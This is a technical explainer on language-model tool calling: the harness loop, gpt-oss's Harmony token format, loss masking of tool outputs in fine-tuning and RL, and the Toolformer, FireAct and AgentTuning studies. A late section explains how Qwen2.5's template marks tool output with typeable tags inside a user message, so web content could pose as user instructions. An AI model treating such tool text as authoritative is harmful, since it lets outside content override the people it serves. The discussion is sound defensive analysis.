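# How language models call tools: the token stream, the training mask, and what follows for reliability and security

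## What a tool call is, and what it means to train on some tokens and not others

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each stored as an integer index into a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats on the longer sequence until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. The probabilities at each step depend only on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the sequence so far. That sequence is called the context, and the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once is its context window.

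A language model can't handle some requests by writing text alone. *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, gives two examples. A model may be wrong about who is president today because its training data stops at some date. It also can't move the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and rename them, because writing about a file doesn't move it. A tool is outside software that helps with these requests, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes a request for the tool, and another program has to carry it out.

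### The loop around the model

Lambert's worked case is printing pi to 50 digits. A model could recite the digits from memory and get one wrong. With a code interpreter available, it can write a program instead, and the work goes like this:

1. **Generate.** The model writes tokens in the ordinary way: an opening marker, a short Python program that computes pi from a fast-converging series, and a closing marker.
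2. **Detect the call.** A surrounding program, the harness, finds the finished request in the model's output. Generation stops there.
3. **Execute.** The harness passes the program to the interpreter, which returns one line of text, 3.14159 and so on to the fiftieth decimal.
4. **Append the output.** The harness turns that line into tokens and adds them to the end of the sequence, inside markers of their own.
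5. **Continue.** The model goes on from the longer sequence and can now copy the digits into a sentence for the user.

The model takes part only in the first and last steps, which are the same operation. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The interpreter's output can reach the model only as tokens in the same sequence as the question and the program. Only their position and the markers around them distinguish its fifty digits from the other tokens.

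If the continuation contains another call, the loop repeats. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness sends the whole history with every request, including all the earlier calls and their outputs, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The server can then reuse the computation it has already done on that part. A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. When the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter stand-in and continues, so "append" is a slight simplification for long tasks.

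For most tools, the developer's own code runs this loop, executing each call and appending the result. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything.

### Tool use, function calling, code execution

People use "tool use", "function calling" and "code execution" interchangeably. Lambert distinguishes them in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook. Tool use is the general arrangement just described. Function calling is tool use in which the arguments must fit a declared schema, a machine-readable description of what the tool accepts. For example, the schema for a weather function might specify one text field named "location". The schema lets the harness check a request before acting on it. Code execution is tool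 use in which the tool is an interpreter, so the request can be any program.

Industry usage is looser. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives "tool calling" as another name for function calling, but then defines a function as one kind of tool, alongside custom tools that take free text. According to the guide, OpenAI gives the model its list of functions by inserting their definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context. The definitions take up space there and are billed like any other input.

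### ReAct, and what became of it

Before late 2022 researchers mostly studied reasoning in text and acting through tools as separate subjects. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put them into one sequence. In their notation an agent at step *t* has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *a* is an action and each *o* an observation, which is to say a tool output. A policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of the next action in that context. ReAct enlarges the set of permitted actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer, and whatever the model does later is conditioned on it.

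The main experiments involved no training. Yao and colleagues put between one and six hand-written examples of thoughts, actions and observations in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model. On Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4% and reasoning without tools scored 29.4%. A hand-labelled sample of HotpotQA answers suggests why the results were mixed. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning without tools and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, such as getting stuck in a loop, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning without tools. Access to Wikipedia stopped the model from inventing facts in this sample, but the rigid alternation of steps seems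 to have made its reasoning worse.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests on a household text game in which several GPT models did better when the prompt did not interleave reasoning with actions. Replacing the thoughts with weak or irrelevant guidance did no harm. These results seriously weaken the claim that ReAct prompting succeeded because it interleaved thoughts with actions. They count less against the format itself, which stayed in use because developers went on to train models in it directly. Lambert's lecture describes the single interleaved stream as the pattern that every modern agent still uses.

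In 2026 the most familiar of those agents are coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which read files, edit them and run tests in long chains for a single user request. Training tasks have grown longer too. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, trained it partly in mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack, where one attempt at a task can run to thousands of tool calls. A model's performance can also depend heavily on the harness. In an NVIDIA experiment that Lambert cites, the same model, before further training, scored 3.8% on a set of software-repair tasks in the Codex harness and 34.6% in another harness called Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning through the Codex harness raised the Codex score to 26.4%, while the same training through Qwen Code, which the model already handled well, added 0.6 points.

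Models learn to call tools well in training, and often for particular tools. Anthropic says Claude calls a handful of standard tools more reliably than custom equivalents because Anthropic trained it on thousands of successful transcripts that used the standard tools' exact definitions.

### The loss on one token

Take a finished transcript as training material. At each position the model receives the true tokens up to that point and outputs its probabilities for the next one. The cross-entropy loss measures how far those probabilities are from the truth. In general it is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but here the true distribution puts 1 on the token that actually came next and 0 on all the others, so a single term survives:

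loss at position t = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training program adds up these losses and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, applies this loss to every token of ordinary documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to example transcripts of the behaviour the developers want. According to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, SFT usually leaves the user's words out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict questions.

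### The loss mask

The device for leaving tokens out is the loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token that counts and a 0 for each that does not. Write m_t for the entry at position *t*. The training loss becomes

L = −(1/M) Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where M is the number of ones. For the pi transcript the mask would normally look like this:

| Part of the transcript | Source | Available as context | Counts in the loss |
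|---|---|---|---|
| The question | User | Yes | No |
| The program and its closing marker | Model | Yes | Yes |
| The fifty digits | Interpreter | Yes | No |
| The sentence that reports them | Model | Yes | Yes |

The closing marker should be a training target because the harness acts only on a finished request, and a model that never learned to write the marker would never finish one.

The third column is the one that people overlook. Raschka, who writes on the practice of training language models, warns that the word "mask" needs care here. A loss mask removes positions from the list of things to predict. It does not remove tokens from the input, and it does not stop later positions from using them through attention, the operation by which the computation at each position draws on earlier ones. (Transformers also have attention masks, which really do hide tokens. The two have little in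 common beyond the name.)

Suppose, for illustration, that each digit is one token and that the model hasn't memorised pi. When the fortieth digit first appears, in the interpreter's output, the model can only guess, so it might give the correct digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. When the same digit appears again in the final sentence, the model can copy it from the output, so the probability might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01. The mask excludes the first loss from training and keeps the second. Training therefore doesn't push the model to guess digits, but it does correct a model that ignores the interpreter's output, because that model would do badly on the final sentence.

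As Raschka explains, the gradients (which indicate how each weight should change) pass from the counted tokens back into the model's internal representations of the masked ones. A model trained with the mask therefore still learns how to process tool outputs, but it isn't directly trained to write them.

Masking tool outputs is a convention, and a training program has to be configured to do it. Lambert justifies it briefly by saying that the model must not learn to predict the external system. But according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a training tool in the open-source library TRL, the option that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages is off by default. With the default settings and an ordinary conversational dataset, the loss includes every part of the conversation. Yao and colleagues also didn't mask tool outputs when they fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000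 successful ReAct transcripts. Their models learned to produce the thoughts, the actions and the observations, including Wikipedia's sentences. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, then beat every prompting method used with a model nearly eight times its size. That comparison was between fine-tuning and prompting, so it doesn't show what masking would have changed.

### Training by reward

In SFT the model imitates existing transcripts, whereas in reinforcement learning it generates its own. The model being trained is called the policy, in the same sense as in ReAct's notation, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the context. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its tool calls and their outputs. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's survey of current methods, describes training as a loop in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, each rollout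 receives a reward, and an update then changes the weights.

The reward is a number, and often it comes only at the end, for example +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. In the simplest methods the update pushes up the quantity

A × Σ m_t log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where A is positive if the rollout did better than some baseline and negative if it did worse. Apart from A and the averaging, this is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. The log-probabilities are the same and so is the mask, which now picks out the tokens that the policy chose itself. All of them share the one verdict. A pointless search in the middle of a successful rollout becomes more likely along with everything else, which is a serious nuisance when, as Lambert notes, a rollout may run to between a hundred thousand and a million tokens. Some developers add smaller rewards along the way for this reason.

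Wolfe describes an experiment called ToRL in which models learned to use a tool more often through rewards, without example transcripts to copy. ToRL started from Qwen models that had only been pretrained, gave them a code interpreter and a prompt that encouraged its use, and set them competition mathematics problems, in most runs with at most one code execution per problem. It rewarded correct answers and masked the interpreter's output from the loss, so the models were not trained to predict that output. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of problems that the model tackled with code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors. An extra penalty for code that failed to run brought no improvement.

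The mask is used only during training. A deployed model has no record of which kinds of token counted in its loss, and no setting that gives the others less weight. Search results enter the context in the same way whether they are useful, empty or misleading. Among the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble returning to sensible reasoning.

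## One weather question in gpt-oss, token by token

Most developers send and receive lists of messages over an API and never see the token sequence that a hosted model works on. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are easier to inspect because anyone can download their weights. People who run the weights directly have to supply tokens in the format that OpenAI used in training, which is called Harmony. OpenAI's guide to Harmony uses a question about the weather in San Francisco as a worked example.

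A chat template turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. In Harmony's template, a message consists of a start token, a header, a message token, the content and an end token. The header gives the role, which identifies whose message it is. The start, message and end tokens are special tokens, vocabulary entries that exist only to mark structure. Their IDs are 200006, 200008 and 200007, in a vocabulary of 201,088.

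OpenAI prints the token IDs for a 36-token reply to the question of what 2 + 2 is. Eight tokens are the answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", and 18 are reasoning, in which the model restates the question and notes that it is simple arithmetic. The other 10 are structure, made up of seven special tokens and three ordinary words in the headers, "analysis", "assistant" and "final". The model samples all 36 tokens the same way, so it can get the structure wrong just as it can get a word wrong.

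### Roles and channels

Harmony has five roles. The system message holds the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort (low, medium or high) and any built-in tools. The developer message holds what most other formats call the system prompt and the definitions of the developer's own functions. The other roles are user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the documented order of authority, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

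OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the models learned this order. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The description leaves out tool outputs, which rank last. No software enforces the ranking while the model runs, so experiments are needed to find out how well models follow it, as a later section discusses.

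Assistant messages also carry a channel, which indicates who should see them. The analysis channel is for reasoning, and the final channel is for the answer. The commentary channel is for calls to the developer's functions and sometimes for a short note telling the user what the model is about to do. Calls to the two built-in tools, a browser and a Python interpreter, normally go in the analysis channel. OpenAI advises developers not to show the analysis channel to users, because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answers.

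### From the question to the answer

The weather example has one instruction, to use a friendly tone, and three functions: one that finds the user's location, one that gets the weather in one place, and one that gets it in several. The whole sequence looks like this:

| Part of the sequence | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Identity, dates, reasoning effort, the list of channels, and a note that function calls go in commentary | The harness, in OpenAI's standard wording |
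| Developer message | The instruction about tone and the three function definitions | The developer; the harness converts the definitions |
| User message | A question about the weather in "SF" | The user |
| Open header | A start token and the word "assistant" | The harness |
| Reasoning | The analysis channel, a sentence naming the function it needs, and an end token | The model |
| Header of the call | A new assistant header with the commentary channel, the recipient `functions.get_current_weather` and the data type JSON | The model |
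| Arguments | `{"location":"San Francisco"}` | The model |
| Stop | The call token, ID 200012 | The model |
| Header of the tool message | The function's name as the role, the assistant as recipient, and the commentary channel | The harness |
| Tool output | `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}` | The weather function |
| Close and reopen | An end token, then a start token and the word "assistant" | The harness |
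| Answer | The final channel, a reply to the user, and the return token, ID 200002 | The model |

OpenAI's example stops at the second open header. The last row shows what would come next in this format. Developers would normally compute the training loss only on the model's rows.

The prompt ends in the middle of a header, just after the harness has written "assistant", so the model starts by writing a channel name. After the reasoning, though, the model writes the next start token and the word "assistant" itself. The architecture doesn't reserve role labels for the harness, so the model could in principle write a tool's name there instead and then invent a result.

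The model receives the function definitions as text in a notation similar to the programming language TypeScript, with comments. A comment on the location field specifies the city and state, as in "San Francisco, CA". The model expanded the user's "SF" to "San Francisco" but left out the state. It also left out the optional unit field, and the function's output gives a temperature of 20 with no unit. To report the temperature correctly, the model has to use another comment in the developer message, which makes Celsius the default. The definitions also don't specify the output's format, because Harmony always declares a function's return type as "any".

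In the model card's version of this example, the prompt defines `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. This is probably a mistake in the document. A harness that received such a call would have no function by that name to run, and would have to append an error message in place of the weather.

### The pause

The call token is a stop token, so generation ends when the model writes it. The harness reads the function's name from the recipient in the header and runs the function.

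The model does no computation for this conversation until the weather result arrives, so the server can work on other people's requests. The function may take a fraction of a second, or a human may have to approve the call first, which could take days. In either case, the next pass starts from the longer sequence, which contains no trace of the delay unless the harness writes one in.

As with Codex, the server can reuse earlier computation. In gpt-oss, as in other models of this type, the result at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so appending tokens doesn't change earlier results. For each token, every layer computes keys, which later positions use to find relevant information, and values, which contain that information. The server can cache both.

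The model card gives enough detail to work out the size of this cache for gpt-oss-120b. The model has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 64, so one token produces

36 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 numbers,

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Half of the layers look back only 128 tokens, so the server can discard their entries for older text. When the tool message arrives, the server computes keys and values for its tokens all together, since it already has the whole message, and then sampling continues one token at a time. If the server has deleted the cache in the meantime, it can rebuild it from the tokens. That takes longer but gives the same result, apart from rounding.

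A cache of this kind is valid only up to the first token that differs, so the template must not change earlier tokens when it adds a tool output. *Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face about training, reports testing this on the templates of 19 model families with a short dummy conversation. Eighteen passed, including gpt-oss. The exception was Qwen3, whose template put an empty reasoning block before a tool call when the call was the last message, but removed the block once the tool output was added.

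### Constraining the arguments

The function definition in the prompt makes well-formed arguments likely but doesn't guarantee them. OpenAI says that a schema for final answers only influences the model when it is in the prompt, so a developer who needs full adherence has to build a grammar and enforce it during sampling. The same applies to tool arguments. Lambert notes that production systems enforce valid JSON this way, often under the name "strict mode".

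The technique is constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out the set V_t of tokens that could come next without breaking the grammar. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summing over all y in V_t.

Suppose the model has written the location in the weather call and closed the quotation marks. The grammar now permits either a closing brace to finish or a comma to add the unit. If, to use invented numbers, the model gives the brace a probability of 0.80, the comma 0.15 and everything else 0.05, the adjusted probabilities are 0.84 for the brace and 0.16 for the comma. If the model adds the unit, the grammar allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit".

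The program has to check whole tokens, which don't always line up with the grammar's units. In OpenAI's arithmetic example, a single token, 16842, covers both a question mark and the quotation mark after it. The grammar may allow the first character of such a token but forbid the second.

Constrained decoding controls only the form of the arguments. "San Francisco" without the state passes, and so would "Paris", because the schema requires only a string and the instruction to include a state is in a comment. Despite its name, Harmony's constrain token, which comes before "json" in the call's header, only introduces the data type. The sampling program has to enforce it.

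### Two places in one question

A question about the weather in two places calls for two tool calls, but gpt-oss can stop after the first. In a thread on OpenAI's model page at Hugging Face, a user described asking in October 2025 for the weather in San Francisco and Japan, with a function that accepted one location. The model's reasoning included a plan to call the function for San Francisco and then for Japan, but the response contained only the San Francisco call because generation had stopped at the first call token.

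Other users removed the call token from the list of stop tokens. The model then produced the second call, but it kept generating after that. In one posted output, it calls a function for the resistance of a copper wire, calls it again for aluminium, and then writes an answer before either call has run. Two users tested the altered configuration on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Their runs often ran out of context, and they suspected endless calls or invented content. One participant guessed that the models never learned to stop after a group of calls. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread, but it fits the posted outputs.

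The harness can still get both answers with the stop token in place by running the loop twice. It runs the San Francisco call and appends the output, and the model can then write the call for Japan. This adds a round trip, though the cache reduces the extra computation. A developer can also provide a function that takes a list of locations, like the third function in OpenAI's weather example.

Other models can return several calls in one response. The sample code in Kimi's *Thinking Models*, a developer guide from Moonshot AI, runs each call and adds a separate tool message with an ID that links it to that call. Once every call has its message, the code prompts the model to continue. The IDs keep results matched to calls, since tools can finish out of order.

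### What happens to the reasoning

In the weather example, the harness sends back the model's reasoning along with the call and the output. The model calls tools partway through a chain of thought, so it needs the earlier part to continue. In the failed request about San Francisco and Japan, the plan to make a second call existed only in the reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model would have to work out again from the question what was still missing.

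OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says to keep all analysis messages since the previous final answer as long as the latest assistant message is a tool call, and to drop them once a new final answer has arrived. Function calls in the commentary channel can stay. If the user then asks about tomorrow, the model still has the call and the weather data in its context, but not the analysis message in which it chose the function.

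Lambert attributes this common practice to the cost of serving models. Reasoning is often much longer than the answer, and leaving it in would fill the context window with text that is mostly no longer needed. For gpt-oss, another reason is that OpenAI designed the format this way and says the models need that format to work properly.

The rule is easy to get wrong in long conversations. According to the documentation for *harmony_utils*, a module in the widely used model-serving program vLLM, OpenAI's own Harmony library drops the reasoning if the last assistant message is a final answer. It doesn't handle conversations in which the client sends back reasoning from several completed turns. vLLM therefore finds the last final answer and removes every analysis message before it.

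Dropping reasoning also changes the token sequence near the start of the model's earlier reply, so the server can't reuse its cache from that point on. Suppose an earlier turn has 1,000 tokens of prompt, 5,000 of reasoning, and 3,000 of calls, outputs and answer. Without the reasoning, the history shrinks to 4,000 tokens, but the server can reuse only about the first 1,000 and has to recompute the other 3,000. With the reasoning, the history is 9,000 tokens long, and the server can reuse nearly all of it. A user of Moonshot AI's Kimi models described this effect in the forum thread *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, reporting that the number of cached tokens grew from one tool call to the next and fell with each new user message. A reply explained that the drop follows from how the history is put together, and recommended keeping all past reasoning to get the most from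 the cache.

Kimi K3, the open model from July 2026, keeps its reasoning across turns. Developers can't turn this off, and Kimi's guide requires them to send back every assistant message complete with its reasoning, both between tool calls and in later turns. The model can then continue an earlier line of reasoning instead of reconstructing it, but the old reasoning takes up room in the context window, and Moonshot AI charges for it. Kimi K2.6 ignores reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer asks for it, while K2.7-code, a programming model, always keeps it.

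### When a provider gets the format wrong

Many people use gpt-oss through companies that host it, and each company has to convert ordinary API messages into Harmony. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrong format can lead to "cascading generation issues and at minimum a worse function calling performance". OpenAI doesn't explain why, but probably an error in an early header gives the model a sequence unlike those it trained on, and the error stays in the context for everything that follows.

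OpenAI also singles out the handling of reasoning. A provider that rightly hides the raw reasoning from end users may also withhold it from the developer, who then can't send it back with the tool output. To catch such problems, OpenAI supplies a test that makes a series of function calls. A sound implementation should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. OpenAI describes the test as a smoke test and recommends running full benchmarks too. OpenAI doesn't say how much bad rendering lowers performance.

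Even the official materials had faults at first. In another thread on OpenAI's model page, a user compared the published chat template with the Harmony guide soon after the release. The template kept old reasoning that it should have dropped, had no place for notes to the user before a call, and wrote "json" without the constrain token. When a second reader pointed out a discrepancy over the return token, an OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong. The model writes the return token when it finishes an answer, but the end token must replace it in the stored history. The call token stays as it is. A participant also found that the call token was missing from the model's default list of stop tokens, so the model kept writing after a call when it should have stopped.

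Faults can also appear late in a task. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on a forum for the LangChain agent library, a developer described an agent that worked well on questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, it sometimes returned a raw Harmony call as its final answer and stopped. The harness had evidently failed to recognise the call and treated it as text. This is a single report, and it doesn't establish whether the model, the hosting company or the library was at fault.

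Newer models still have this problem. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 with its format defined in a Python file and no standard template. In July 2026, a contributor on the model's page reported that a template others had written within hours of the release never reproduced the format exactly when a conversation declared tools. The contributor also found that Moonshot AI's own code skips messages with the developer role. An application that puts its instructions in a developer message, as OpenAI's API encourages, would lose them without any error. To check a replacement template, the contributor compared its output with the original code's on 24,000 random conversations and reported that every one matched byte for byte.

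### Tool output in a user message

Harmony puts the tool's name in the role position, whereas Qwen2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba, labels the tool's result as a user message. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* lists the 18 tokens that Qwen2.5's template adds when a calculator returns 4. Only the digit comes from the calculator. The sequence begins with Qwen's start token (151644) and the word "user" (872), just as it would if a person had asked what 2 + 2 is. A tag announcing a tool response follows, then the digit, a closing tag, an end token, and a new assistant header so that generation can resume.

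In Qwen2.5's format, only the tags inside the message distinguish the calculator's output from something the user typed. The markers around tool *calls* are single special tokens, but the template writes the tags around tool *outputs* in ordinary tokens (an angle bracket, "tool", "_response" and so on), so a web page can contain the same characters. In Harmony, special tokens separate the header from the content, and a web page can't produce those as long as the harness encodes everything a tool returns as plain text. Harmony's documentation ranks users above tools, but a model using Qwen2.5's format could apply such a ranking only by relying on tags that anyone can type.

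## Toolformer and its successors: supervised training on tool transcripts

A model has to learn any call format from examples, and in early 2023 there were few. Web pages contain plenty of sums and facts, but they almost never show where the author stopped to use a calculator. Human annotators could write such records, but slowly and at some expense. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write them instead.

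Toolformer used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of ordinary web text. It used five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. In one example, the original sentence is about a test that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed. The augmented text adds `Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29` in brackets just before the 29% and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

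### Choosing which calls to keep

For each tool, Schick and colleagues wrote a prompt that gave a few example calls and ended with the text to annotate. They computed the probability that GPT-J would start a call at each position in the text. By default, they kept up to five positions where this probability was above 5% and sampled up to five calls at each. Then they ran all the calls.

Most of the calls were useless, so the important step was the filter. Suppose a text consists of tokens x_1 to x_n and a proposed call sits just before x_i. The filter uses a weighted version of the cross-entropy loss on the tokens that follow the call:

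L_i(z) = −Σ w_{j−i} log p(x_j | z, x_1, …, x_{j−1}), summing over j from i to n.

Here z is some extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call and zero after that, so a result has to help almost immediately. Schick and colleagues compared two quantities:

L_i⁺ = L_i(the call with its result)

L_i⁻ = min[ L_i(nothing), L_i(the call without its result) ]

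Toolformer kept the call if L_i⁻ − L_i⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few candidates. The weights add up to 1, so a difference of 1.0 means the next few tokens became about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average.

The minimum includes the second term because a call can help predict the text that follows even without its result. The prompt contained the whole text, including the part after the call, so GPT-J could propose a question that revealed the words that followed. Comparing against the call without its result removes that advantage.

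A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure of 6,853 kilometres, returned the same figure and scored 2.08, meaning the call made the following tokens about eight times as probable. In a sentence about 85 patients (23%), GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But the scores don't always match usefulness. A calendar call that returned a date in April just before a mention of an Easter egg hunt scored only 0.33, although Schick and colleagues judged it useful. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned the chart history of a 1971 song and scored 0.92, just under the default threshold.

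At these thresholds, the search engine yielded about 61,000 examples and the calculator 3,680. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inefficient for some tools, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### Whether the results counted in the loss

The filter computes the loss only on the original text after the call and uses the tool's result as context. For fine-tuning, Schick and colleagues inserted the surviving calls and results into the texts and trained GPT-J with "a standard language modeling objective", which normally means a loss on every token. They mention no mask in their method or training details, so the loss apparently covered the results too.

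Training on the tool results may even have helped. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 14.8 with its tools switched off, compared with 9.6 for a GPT-J trained on the same kind of web text without calls. Schick and colleagues suggest that seeing many calculations with their results improved the model's arithmetic. Masked training might have produced some of this gain, because the model would still have practised setting up sums and reading the results. With its tools on, the model scored 40.4, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

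When the trained model writes the arrow, the harness stops generation, runs the tool, and inserts the result and the closing bracket. The arrow works like Harmony's call token, so the model has to learn to write it. The model never has to write the closing bracket after a result, but it was trained to do so anyway because the loss covered every token.

The model also called tools too rarely. With ordinary decoding, it called one on only 8.5% of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. Schick and colleagues therefore let it open a call whenever the opening bracket was among the ten most likely tokens, and limited it to one call per input to prevent loops. It then called a tool on every question, and its score rose from 19.3 to 26.3.

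Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as the input to another, or search again after a poor result. GPT-J had proposed each call independently, so the training text contained no chains of calls.

### Training on whole transcripts

ReAct transcripts contain chains of calls, and by 2023 GPT-4 could produce them in large numbers. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned smaller models on 500 transcripts in which GPT-4 had answered HotpotQA questions correctly with a Google search tool. Fine-tuning raised the HotpotQA score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 14.8% with prompting to 26.2%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 31.4% to 39.2%. The Llama models couldn't learn the format from only 100 or 200 transcripts.

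Fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to bad tool outputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced half of the search results with random ones, the prompted model's score fell from 31.4% to 22.6%, while the fine-tuned model's fell only from 39.2% to 37.2%. They suggest this is because the training transcripts already included noisy searches and showed GPT-4 recovering from them.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested the mask directly. They fine-tuned two sizes of model on four mixtures of transcripts, once with the search results masked and once without:

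| Training transcripts | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 13B, masked | 13B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 26.0 | 26.2 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| ReAct and reasoning without tools | 24.0 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| ReAct and self-reflection | 25.2 | 24.8 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| All three | 26.0 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |

Masking gave a higher score in four comparisons, a lower score in three and the same score in one. The two largest differences were both in favour of training without the mask. The averages are 27.3 with the mask and 28.0 without it, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the search results, which they call world modelling, had no consistent effect.

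The models are labeled CodeLlama, a programming model, in the rows of the appendix table but Llama-2 in its caption. The caption is probably right, because the unmasked ReAct scores, 26.2 and 34.4, exactly match the Llama-2 scores in the main results. If so, the main Llama-2 runs had no mask, like the original ReAct fine-tuning. The search tool returned only a short snippet each time, so the mask removed fewer tokens than it would for an agent that reads whole web pages.

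Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, published in the same month, did use a mask. They gathered 1,866 transcripts, mostly from GPT-4, on six kinds of task, including household text games, online shopping and database queries. For all but one task they kept only transcripts with a perfect final reward. They wrote each transcript as

(u_1, a_1, …, u_n, a_n),

where each *a* is the model's output and each *u* is its input from the user or the environment. They then put everything into the format of a chatbot conversation, so that they could mix it with ordinary chat data, and computed the loss only on the model's output. In their notation, training raises log π(y | x), where y is a response and x is the history before it. A tool output therefore appears only in x.

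Zeng and colleagues state this rule in one sentence of their training setup and give no reason for it. The mask probably came with the chat format, since chat training already excluded the user's words from the loss and tool outputs took the user's position. Zeng and colleagues tested other choices more carefully. On unfamiliar tasks, a mixture of 20% agent transcripts and 80% ordinary chat worked best, and training on agent transcripts alone did worse. Leaving failed transcripts in the data lowered the overall score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.65 to 0.47.

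### The mask, span by span

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the current rule for agent transcripts, which is the one used for the pi transcript: 1 for what the model wrote and 0 for the rest. The tokens at the boundaries need more care. If a developer fine-tuned gpt-oss on the San Francisco weather transcript, the mask would look like this:

| Span | Written by | Mask |
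|---|---|---|
| System, developer and user messages | Harness, developer and user | 0 |
| Start token and "assistant" | Harness | 0 |
| Channel token and name, reasoning, end token | Model | 1 |
| Start token, "assistant", and the rest of the call's header | Model | 1 |
| Arguments | Model | 1 |
| Call token | Model | 1 |
| Start token and header of the tool message | Harness | 0 |
| The weather data | Weather function | 0 |
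| End token, start token and "assistant" | Harness | 0 |
| Channel token and name, answer, return token | Model | 1 |

The pair "start token, assistant" appears three times, but the model wrote only the one between its reasoning and its call. It has to be able to write the pair there again. A program that masked every header would exclude that occurrence from training, along with the name of the function to call.

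The call token needs a mask value of 1, like the closing marker in the pi transcript. The next token, which opens the tool message, needs a 0. If it counted toward the loss, training would teach the model to follow each call with a tool header. This is harmless as long as the harness stops generation at the call token, but some gpt-oss users ran the model without that stop. A model trained on tool headers could then go on to write the weather data itself.

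An indexing mistake can cause this fault. The model computes its probabilities for token t at position t − 1, but the loss on that prediction must use the mask entry for token t. If a program uses the entry for token t − 1 instead, each model-written span loses its first token and gains the token after its last. In the weather transcript, the special tokens just before the channel names "analysis" and "final" would be left out of the loss, and the start token of the tool message would be included.

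Verma recommends labelling each span's source while building the transcript, because the sources are hard to recover afterwards from one long string. Some training tools try to recover them anyway. TRL's option for training only on the assistant's messages looks for markers in the chat template that show where the assistant's text begins and ends. According to Verma, the template for Qwen3.5, a newer Qwen model, has no such markers. Depending on the version, TRL then either reports an error or produces a mask of all zeros, from which the model learns nothing.

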